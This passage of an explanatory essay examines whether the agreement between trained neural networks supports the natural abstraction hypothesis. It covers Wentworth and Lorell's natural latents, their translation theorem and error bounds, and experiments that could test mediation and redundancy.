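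On a more radical version of this view, even the summaries physicists use depend on the observer. To define the entropy of a gas, someone has to decide which arrangements of molecules count as the same, and an observer with finer instruments could decide differently. If so, even pooling every dataset ever collected wouldn't remove the human point of view. Abstraction theory already includes part of this idea, since natural latents are relative to a division of the world into parts. But the theory's defenders can reply that chaos in a gas erases the fine detail for every observer whose measurements are even slightly imperfect. Observers can still choose how to group the arrangements, but most choices would be useless for prediction.

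### Isn't the data part of the world?

The Platonic hypothesis can be defended on the grounds that shared data and shared reality are compatible explanations, because the data reflect reality. Asked why language and vision models align, Isola said "they're both shadows of the same world." People decide how many pictures of trees to take, but bark tends to appear below leaves in those pictures because trees grow that way, so two networks that both learn this pattern have learned something about trees.

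Huh and colleagues use colour as an example. They estimated how similar colours are from how often the colours appear close together in photographs, and separately from how language models trained only on text represent colour words. Both methods roughly recovered the arrangement that people perceive, with reds near oranges and far from blues.

The example also shows the limits of the defence. Cameras record three bands of light because human eyes respond to three, and people invented the colour words. Photographs and colour words designed for bees might agree with each other just as well but arrange the colours differently. The agreement between the human sources could therefore come from the physics of light, the human eye, or both.

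Convergence also doesn't show which shared concepts come from outside human culture. Any two large language models will represent unicorns as having one horn, because their training text consistently describes unicorns that way. Their representations of horses match for the same reason. "Unicorn" may be a natural abstraction of human writing, as a defender of the hypothesis could say, but then agreement between language models is evidence about that writing. We need other evidence to tell how much of the writing's structure also exists outside it.

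### What would separate the explanations?

Each explanation implies that a different change should reduce agreement between networks the most. They also have different implications for the features that don't match.

| Why networks agree | What should reduce agreement most | What unmatched features should be like |
|---|---|---|
| People made the data | Data that people neither made nor selected | Traces of differences between datasets |
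| Networks learn in similar ways | A different architecture or training method | Traces of a network's design |
| Networks face similar pressures | A different objective, or new demands such as robustness | Useful under one set of pressures |
| Observers overlap in senses, scale and goals | Different sensors, scales or uses | Systematic, and suited to the observer |
| The world has natural abstractions | None of these, if the networks are general and capable enough | Errors, or details that matter only locally |

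Quanta Magazine ranks the evidence by how much the models' training data differs. Strong models trained on the same data may agree only because they learned the same quirks of the dataset. Agreement between models trained on different datasets is better evidence that they are learning about the world, and agreement between models trained on different types of data is better still.

There is already some evidence of the second kind. In 2015 Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi stitched together a network trained to recognise objects and another trained to recognise places, and the combined network performed well. The early layers were more interchangeable than the later ones, as one would expect if edges are more universal than concepts. Luca Moschella and colleagues later connected an encoder trained on English to a decoder trained on French. These results count against an extreme version of the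 shared-data explanation, in which only overlap between the training files matters. They don't rule out a broader version, since people took both sets of photographs, and English and French speakers live in similar ways.

The evidence is weakest for networks trained on different types of data. Besides the problems with pictures and captions, Koepke and colleagues found that more capable language models matched a video model only slightly better and an audio model no better, possibly because the audio captions were very short. They also cite a 2025 study by Hadgi and colleagues, who found weaker alignment with text for networks trained only on three-dimensional shapes, unless researchers carefully selected which part of the activations to compare. Huh and colleagues say that robotics hasn't shown the same convergence yet, and suggest that it lacks enough varied data.

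Non-human data would test the shared-data explanation most directly, and one study already offers some evidence of this kind. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes a comparison of seven models that predict the forces between atoms. Different groups developed the models with different designs and data, yet all seven organised atomic surroundings in remarkably similar ways and preserved trends from the periodic table. The atoms had no human-written captions, so human language can't explain this agreement, though physicists did choose which materials to include and how to calculate the forces.

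The same result does much less to distinguish between the other explanations. All seven models predict the same physical quantities, so anyone who thinks that similar pressures produce similar concepts would also have expected them to agree. To separate that view from abstraction theory, researchers would need networks that observe the same things with different sensors and for different purposes. For example, they could train one network on radar recordings of a forest to predict wind damage, and another on sound recordings of the same forest to predict which birds will arrive. If both developed a feature that tracked individual trees, neither shared training data nor a shared objective could explain it.

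Predicting birds may not require representing individual trees, so a failure would be ambiguous. The researchers could start with two copies of the radar network, change only the architecture, then only the sensor, then only the task, and record how far agreement falls at each step. Several measures of agreement would show whether the networks lose broad categories or only finer detail, and shuffled data would show how much agreement to expect by chance.

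## Do any of these findings show that a feature is a natural latent?

If the radar network and the sound network both developed a feature for individual trees, that would be good evidence that different learners converge on the same concept. It wouldn't show that the feature is a natural latent, because a feature could appear in every network and still fail the mediation condition. Wentworth and Lorell chose their two conditions, mediation and redundancy, because of a theorem about translation. The theorem also helps in judging how close each finding comes to their theory.

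### The translation theorem

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each reason by Bayes' rule and have each built a probabilistic model of the same environment. They make three assumptions:

- Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe.
- They agree on how to divide the observables into two parts, X1 and X2.
- Each agent's latent mediates between X1 and X2.

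Otherwise the two latents can differ in any way. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent ΛA is a function of Bob's latent ΛB, whichever latent Bob uses. According to the theorem, she has this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. Her latent already satisfies mediation, so it only has to satisfy redundancy as well to be natural.

To see why redundancy is enough, suppose that Alice can compute her latent from X1 alone and also from X2 alone. Bob's latent mediates between X1 and X2, so once we fix its value, anything computed from X1 is independent of anything computed from X2. Alice's latent can be computed from either, so it must be independent of itself. Only a constant is independent of itself, so Alice's latent has just one possible value once we know Bob's.

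Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use X1 as his latent. X1 mediates trivially, since someone who knows X1 can learn nothing more about it from X2. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might use, it must be a function of X1 and, by the same argument, of X2.

In the example where X1 = (A, B, N1) and X2 = (A, B, N2), if Alice uses (A, B) as her latent, Bob can work it out from his own, whether he uses (A, B, N1) or the whole of X2. But if Alice adds N1 to her latent and Bob uses X2, he can't recover N1.

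The theorem also survives small errors. If εmed is the mediation error of Bob's latent and εred is the redundancy error of Alice's, then

H(ΛA | ΛB) ≤ εmed + 2εred.

*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* restates the theorem using mutual information, and in that language the bound takes only a few lines. Start from

H(ΛA | ΛB) = H(ΛA | ΛB, X1) + I(ΛA; X1 | ΛB).

The first term on the right is at most εred, because X1 nearly determines Alice's latent. The second term is at most εmed + εred, because once Bob's latent is known, any further information X1 gives about Alice's latent is either information about X2 (at most εmed) or about whatever X2 leaves undetermined (at most εred). In the example of the coin flipped in two batches of 1,000, Bob's latent could be the bias, which mediates exactly, and Alice's could be the median of the first batch, with a redundancy error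 of 0.058 bits. Someone who knows the bias therefore has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

Applying the theorem to real networks takes care. Two language models may make similar predictions about the same text, but a vision model and a language model don't have the same observables. The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists, not that an agent can compute it. Chan, Lang and Jenner pointed out in their 2023 review that some functions are easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse, so an agent could have all the information in a concept without being able to use it.

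In their introduction, Wentworth and Lorell cite sparse autoencoders and the paper by Huh and colleagues as part of the "ample empirical evidence" that concepts converge in practice. They present their theorem as a step towards explaining when convergence is guaranteed, and they don't offer these findings as a test of the theorem.

### How far does each finding get?

The table orders five claims by how close they come to the theorem. A claim closer to the theorem doesn't always imply the ones further from it, since two networks could share a feature and still differ in their overall geometry.

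| Claim | Best evidence for it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A concept can be read out of one network linearly | Linear probes, and the dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues | Whether any other network has the concept |
| Two networks have similar geometry | The neighbour scores of Huh and colleagues and of Gröger and colleagues | Which concepts produce the similarity |
| Single features match across networks | The paired dictionaries of Lan and colleagues | How many features match, and whether a match carries the same information |
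| One network's latent is a function of another's | The embedding translator of Jha and colleagues, for some pairs of text models | Whether the translation would work for other latents |
| The latent satisfies mediation and redundancy | None | |

The embedding translator comes closest to showing that a feature is a natural latent. When it converts Granite's embeddings into GTR's, it ranks the right passage first 99% of the time, so each passage's GTR embedding must be close to a function of its Granite embedding. But if two networks each keep nearly everything about a passage, their embeddings will be functions of each other, whatever concepts the networks use. For example, if Alice and Bob both store (A, B, N1), each can translate the other's latent perfectly, even though the latent isn't natural and an agent who stored X2 could not work it out.

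So the most important part of the theorem is that it applies to "whichever latent Bob happens to use". Researchers can't establish this by comparing pairs of networks, because there could always be another network with a different latent. They could establish it by checking mediation and redundancy, which involve only one agent's latent and the observables. In principle, then, they need just one network to test for a natural latent, and can compare it with others afterwards to check the theorem's assumptions.

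### A feature that every network shares

Suppose that researchers train a thousand networks on the two-part system, and in every one they find a direction from which a linear probe recovers A perfectly. The feature is universal, and it is also redundant because A appears in both X1 and X2. This would be a strong result by the usual standards of interpretability.

But A alone is too small to be a natural latent over X1 and X2, because B still links them. Given A, each part has two uncertain bits left, but together they have only three, so

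I(X1; X2 | A) = 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 bit,

and mediation fails.

Translation between agents can fail when their latents don't mediate. If one agent's only latent is A and another's is B, both latents are redundant, but neither agent can work out the other's. The theorem doesn't apply because neither latent mediates. A redundant latent that also mediates contains everything the parts share, so it is unique up to relabelling.

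Real features probably fail in the same way. In a collection of French and English documents, let X1 and X2 be the first and second halves of each document. Either half is enough to identify the language, so the feature "French" satisfies redundancy very well. But the two halves of a French document usually also share a topic, a style and many names, so someone who knows only that the document is in French can still learn a lot about the second half by reading the first.

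We can say how badly such a feature fails. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, a 2026 LessWrong post, derives a rule that holds for any latent L and any two observables:

I(X2; L | X1) + I(X1; L | X2) = I(L; X1, X2) − I(X1; X2) + I(X1; X2 | L).

The left side adds up the two redundancy errors, in the weaker sense that defines stochastic natural latents. If L is perfectly redundant, the left side is zero and I(L; X1, X2) is just the entropy of L. Rearranging then gives

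I(X1; X2 | L) = I(X1; X2) − H(L).

A yes-or-no feature has at most one bit of entropy, and one present in one document in a thousand has about 0.011 bits. Two halves of a document surely share far more information than that, so a single sparse feature cannot mediate between them, however clean and universal it is.

It would be unfair to test only whether a single feature such as "French" accounts for everything that two halves of a document share. A fairer test might be whether a large set of features mediates jointly, or whether a single feature mediates between parts that have little else in common. For example, if the parts are just (A, N1) and (A, N2), A passes both conditions exactly.

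### Why does mediation go unchecked?

Most interpretability methods test whether something is present. A probe shows that the activations contain information about French, and changing the activations shows that this information affects the output. Mediation requires that, once we know the latent, the two parts contain no further information about each other. To test this, a researcher has to estimate how much two complicated things depend on each other at each value of the latent, and a low estimate may just mean that her method was too weak to detect the dependence. In the two-bit system, for instance, someone who holds A fixed and compares only the noise bits will find no dependence, because she hasn't looked at B.

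Both of Wentworth and Lorell's conditions also have meaning only once someone has divided the input, or the world behind it, into parts. Researchers generally don't make this division in their experiments. They feed a network whole inputs and ask what each feature responds to.

The word "mediates" can mislead here. Interpretability researchers often say that a component of a network mediates an effect, meaning that the input influences the output through that component. They test this by intervening on the component. The test is about the network's computation, so two parts of the world could still be strongly dependent on each other after conditioning on a feature that passes.

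### Who chooses the parts?

The feature A fails with one pair of parts and passes with another, so a researcher who chooses the parts after finding a feature can usually make it pass by discarding whatever else the parts have in common. This is Worrall's problem of adjustable parameters, and the remedy is again to fix the parts before looking at the results.

Readers of Wentworth and Lorell's posts noticed the difficulty. One imagined taking a doughnut from each of three boxes. All three boxes have the same ratio of big to small doughnuts, but only the first two have the same ratio of vanilla to chocolate. The reader asked whether the extra link between those two boxes means that there is no natural latent, even though all three have something in common. Another reader suggested splitting each doughnut into its size and its flavour and looking for a latent over the sizes alone, but he conceded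 that one could do this with almost anything. Some way of slicing the data would probably reveal something shared by car tyres, trees, hydrogen atoms, wallpapers and philosophy papers, so this method can't distinguish abstractions from arbitrary similarities.

Chan, Lang and Jenner had raised a more basic version of the objection in their review. If two particles on a line are always on the same side of zero, either particle's position is enough to tell which side they are on. The side is therefore redundant information when the parts are the two positions. But a physicist could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The side can still be worked out from the centre of mass but not from the distance, so it is no longer redundant. Both descriptions are common in physics and contain the same information.

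Wentworth replied that the universe has a preferred division into parts. Physical influences are local, so he takes small patches of space and time as the parts. He thinks it makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of five distant patches, and an agent's senses won't normally present the world that way. One of the reviewers wasn't convinced, because a centre of mass also combines distant things and seems reasonable. A physicist in the same discussion was more sympathetic. He had met a similar problem in quantum mechanics, where he and others also use spatial locality to pick out the preferred variables, and he called it about as fundamental a constraint as there is in physics.

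I think locality is a sensible starting point, but it doesn't settle every case. One reader of the review asked about the number three. If a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water are on the floor, nobody can learn that there are three objects by examining only the rug. "Three" therefore fails redundancy if each object is a part, though it's hard to think of a concept that more minds would share.

Choosing the parts is even harder with text. Adjacent paragraphs on a web page may describe events on different continents, or the same event twice. Partly for this reason, Wentworth wants interpretability researchers to concentrate on image networks. Pixels have a simpler relation to the physical world than words do, and words are already human abstractions. With photographs, a researcher could choose two distant regions of the scene, or the views from two cameras, as the parts in advance.

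### How much error should a test allow?

No feature of a real network will satisfy both conditions exactly. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, an earlier post in the same series, explains why using older work in information theory. In 1973 Gács and Körner measured what two variables share by the largest latent that someone could compute with certainty from either one. In 1975 Wyner used the simplest latent that mediates between them. The two measures rarely agree, and an exact natural latent exists only if they do.

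If X2 copies a fair bit X1, except that a fresh coin toss replaces the copy 1% of the time, the mutual information falls only from 1 bit to 0.955. But the Gács–Körner measure falls to zero, because someone who sees one bit can no longer be certain of the other. A survey of this literature, *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026), describes the same limitation, that the measure captures only deterministic shared structure.

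A useful test therefore has to measure the errors and set a limit on how large they can be. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* calculates the smallest possible errors for two noisy measurements with a joint normal distribution. If a latent mediates exactly, its redundancy error for each measurement approaches half a bit as the correlation between the measurements increases. Allowing some mediation error can reduce the larger of the two errors to about a fifth of a bit, but no further. At perfect correlation, both errors suddenly drop to zero because either measurement can serve as the latent.

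The half bit also appears when Alice and Bob each roll the same biased die many times. Bob's rolls double Alice's data about the bias. This halves the variance of her estimate, which gives her ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits of information however many rolls she started with.

An error of half a bit is small for a temperature known to twenty bits of precision but large for a yes-or-no feature, which carries at most one bit. Anyone running a test should therefore report the errors alongside the amount of information in the latent, and compare them with the smallest errors any latent could achieve on the same data.

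### Has anyone measured either condition?

No study published by late 2026 appears to have measured both conditions for a feature that a network learned on its own, though several have measured something related.

*Gacs-Korner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (2022) comes closest to showing redundancy. It trains a network on pairs of views of the same thing and separates what both views contain from what only one contains. The method can estimate shared information in realistic data, which had long been difficult. But its training objective rewards the network for finding the shared part, so its success doesn't show that an ordinary network would find it.

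*Shannon observables* (2025) measures redundancy between individual units in trained networks. In a network that compresses and rebuilds pictures of faces, the layers that rebuild the picture carry information about it more redundantly than compressing layers of the same size. Removing one neuron from an ordinary network lowered its accuracy by 2.8–16.9% on average, depending on the layer, but by less than 0.3% in networks trained with dropout, which switches neurons off at random. Redundancy between neurons can therefore come from the training method, so it doesn't by itself show that a feature is a natural latent, which has to be redundant across parts of the world.

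*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, studies which dictionary features of Google's Gemma models still depend on each other after controlling for the other features. The resulting networks of links are sparse and stable, and they often join features with related meanings. Testing mediation also requires a test of conditional dependence, but between two parts of the data, with the features held fixed.

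The best evidence on mediation may come from the fractal patterns that Shai and others predicted and found in transformers. These patterns represent an observer's beliefs about the hidden state of the process that generates the data. Such beliefs contain everything in the past that helps predict the future, so they mediate exactly between the two. They generally fail redundancy, though, because someone who sees only the future can't work out what the observer believed beforehand. A has the reverse problem. The network was trained to predict, which requires mediation but not redundancy, so it learned a mediator that isn't redundant.

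In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell also spent three or four months on an image editor that would change natural latents inside a trained image generator. They hoped these latents would match human concepts better than the variables other editors use, so that a user could, say, move one person's head. The editor didn't work very well, and they later called the project a mistake because it taught them so little. They had deliberately tried the quickest and crudest approach at every step, so the failure is only weak evidence against the theory.

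A LessWrong reader asked how one might find natural latents in a model like Llama. A proponent of the theory suggested finding a candidate inside the network by any method that works, then checking whether it satisfies the conditions over some choice of variables. How to check this was still a big open question. Another reader proposed training networks directly to find latents that make their inputs independent, then comparing those latents with the variables scientists use. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* suggests that its results could lead to a test on learned representations, but leaves this for later work.

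### Two lines of work that haven't met

Wentworth offers an explanation for this gap in the 2025 edition of *The Plan*, where he divides research on natural abstraction into two lines. The "territory-first" line starts from physical systems and asks which summaries suit them, regardless of what mind is observing them. It includes the gas in the box, the Telephone Theorem and natural latents. The "mind-first" line compares trained networks, which is the work he calls wide open. He and Lorell have spent most of the past few years on the territory-first line.

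He wants more from the mind-first line than a catalogue of matching features. Ideally, researchers would discover general laws for how patterns in the environment get built into a network, without knowing the patterns beforehand, and could then use those laws to read natural abstractions off a network trained on the real world. He expects this to need singular learning theory, the mathematics that relates what a network learns to the shape of its space of possible weights, or something like it. A commenter objected that the standard version of that theory describes an idealised learner that considers every possible set of weights, while real training only moves step by step from the network's current weights.

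*Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations*, which Wentworth posted in November 2025, says success would require proving that many kinds of mind, trained in many ways and for many goals, end up with equivalent internal representations. The translation theorem doesn't prove this, since it assumes agents who already have latents and gives conditions under which one can translate the other's. Wentworth would count it as strong evidence that concepts are natural if separate arguments from translation, from the environment and from the structure of minds all picked out the same ones. So far the interpretability findings could be used as evidence in the argument from the structure of minds, while natural latents belong to the arguments from translation and the environment.

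### Does the broad hypothesis need the formalism?

One can argue that none of this matters much for the natural abstraction hypothesis itself. Wentworth proposed the hypothesis years before he defined natural latents, and it isn't stated in terms of mediation. People had good evidence that gases have temperatures long before anyone could derive temperature from the motion of molecules. Similarly, if networks keep learning recognisable concepts that match across models, that could support the broad claim even if natural latents turn out to be the wrong way to formalise it.

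The reply is right within limits, and the theorem gives it some support. The argument that redundancy is enough doesn't use the assumption that Alice's own latent mediates. So any agent whose latent fully accounts for what two parts share must be able to work out every redundant feature of those parts, including A and "French". A researcher could check redundancy fairly easily by training one probe on the first halves of documents and another on the second halves, then measuring how often they agree. A feature that passed would be available to every agent that met the theorem's assumptions, which is a partial form of convergence.

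The rival explanations also lead us to expect recognisable, matching features, so finding more of them does little to favour the broad hypothesis. The formalism could allow a better test because it distinguishes environments that have a natural latent from those that don't. Researchers could build artificial worlds with a clear natural latent and others with none, like the noisy copy, while keeping the amount of shared information the same. For each world, they could then train varied networks on the same data. If the networks agreed much more closely in the worlds with natural latents, shared data couldn't explain the difference. If they agreed equally well in both kinds of world, natural latents would not be what makes networks converge.
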